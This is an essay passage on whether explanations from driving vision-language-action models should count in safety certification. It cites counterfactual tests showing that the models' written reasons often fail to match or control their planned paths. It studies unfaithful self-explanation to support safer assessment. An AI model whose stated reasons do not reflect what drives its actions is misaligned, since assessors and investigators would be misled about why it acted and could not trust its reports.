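The argument for including explanations in a safety case starts with the limits of testing. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness, roadworks and gulls, have more than a million combinations, and a developer could not test 3,000 separate encounters for each. A developer who knows what the model relies on can reason about untested combinations. For instance, if gulls have no influence on the model, results from obstacle frames without gulls also apply to obstacle frames with them. Priyadershi and Frtunikj add that engineers who certify software under ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 or NHTSA's guidelines can question and audit a model that outputs reasons for its decisions. Japan's concern about root causes in end-to-end systems also supports using explanations, because an investigator needs some account of why a car acted as it did.

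The argument against relying on explanations is that they can be convincing and wrong. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that write reasons before planning. When the newer Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its planned path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly less often than chance. For AutoVLA, on a different dataset, the figure was 187 of 202. The end of the path is a crude measure for Alpamayo, since a car that nudges right around a truck may be back in its lane a few seconds later, or the road may bend left.

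Manalu and colleagues' other tests don't have this weakness. The researchers changed the meaning of a model's own text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and let the model plan again from the same images. In Alpamayo-1.5, this changed the path at most about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. In AutoVLA and a fourth model, ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with dots usually mattered more than changing what it said. When the researchers erased the object that a model had named as its reason, the new text no longer mentioned it, but the path did not always follow the new text. This helps explain the results in fog. The wording and the path can change together because both depend on the same degraded images, even if the wording has little control over the path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj likewise call the link a correlation and say that certification will have to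 deal with the gap.

On this evidence, a written reason or a saliency map should carry no weight in certification by itself. Explanations can still be more than a development aid, because they can contain testable claims. For example, if a model ignores birds in the sky, adding gulls should leave its output unchanged, and 3,000 independent frames without a change would be evidence that an assessor could use. An explanation that suggests a problem also deserves more attention than a reassuring one. If a map or a sentence suggests that the car brakes because of the horizon, the developer should have to investigate before the car drives, even if every test score has been excellent.
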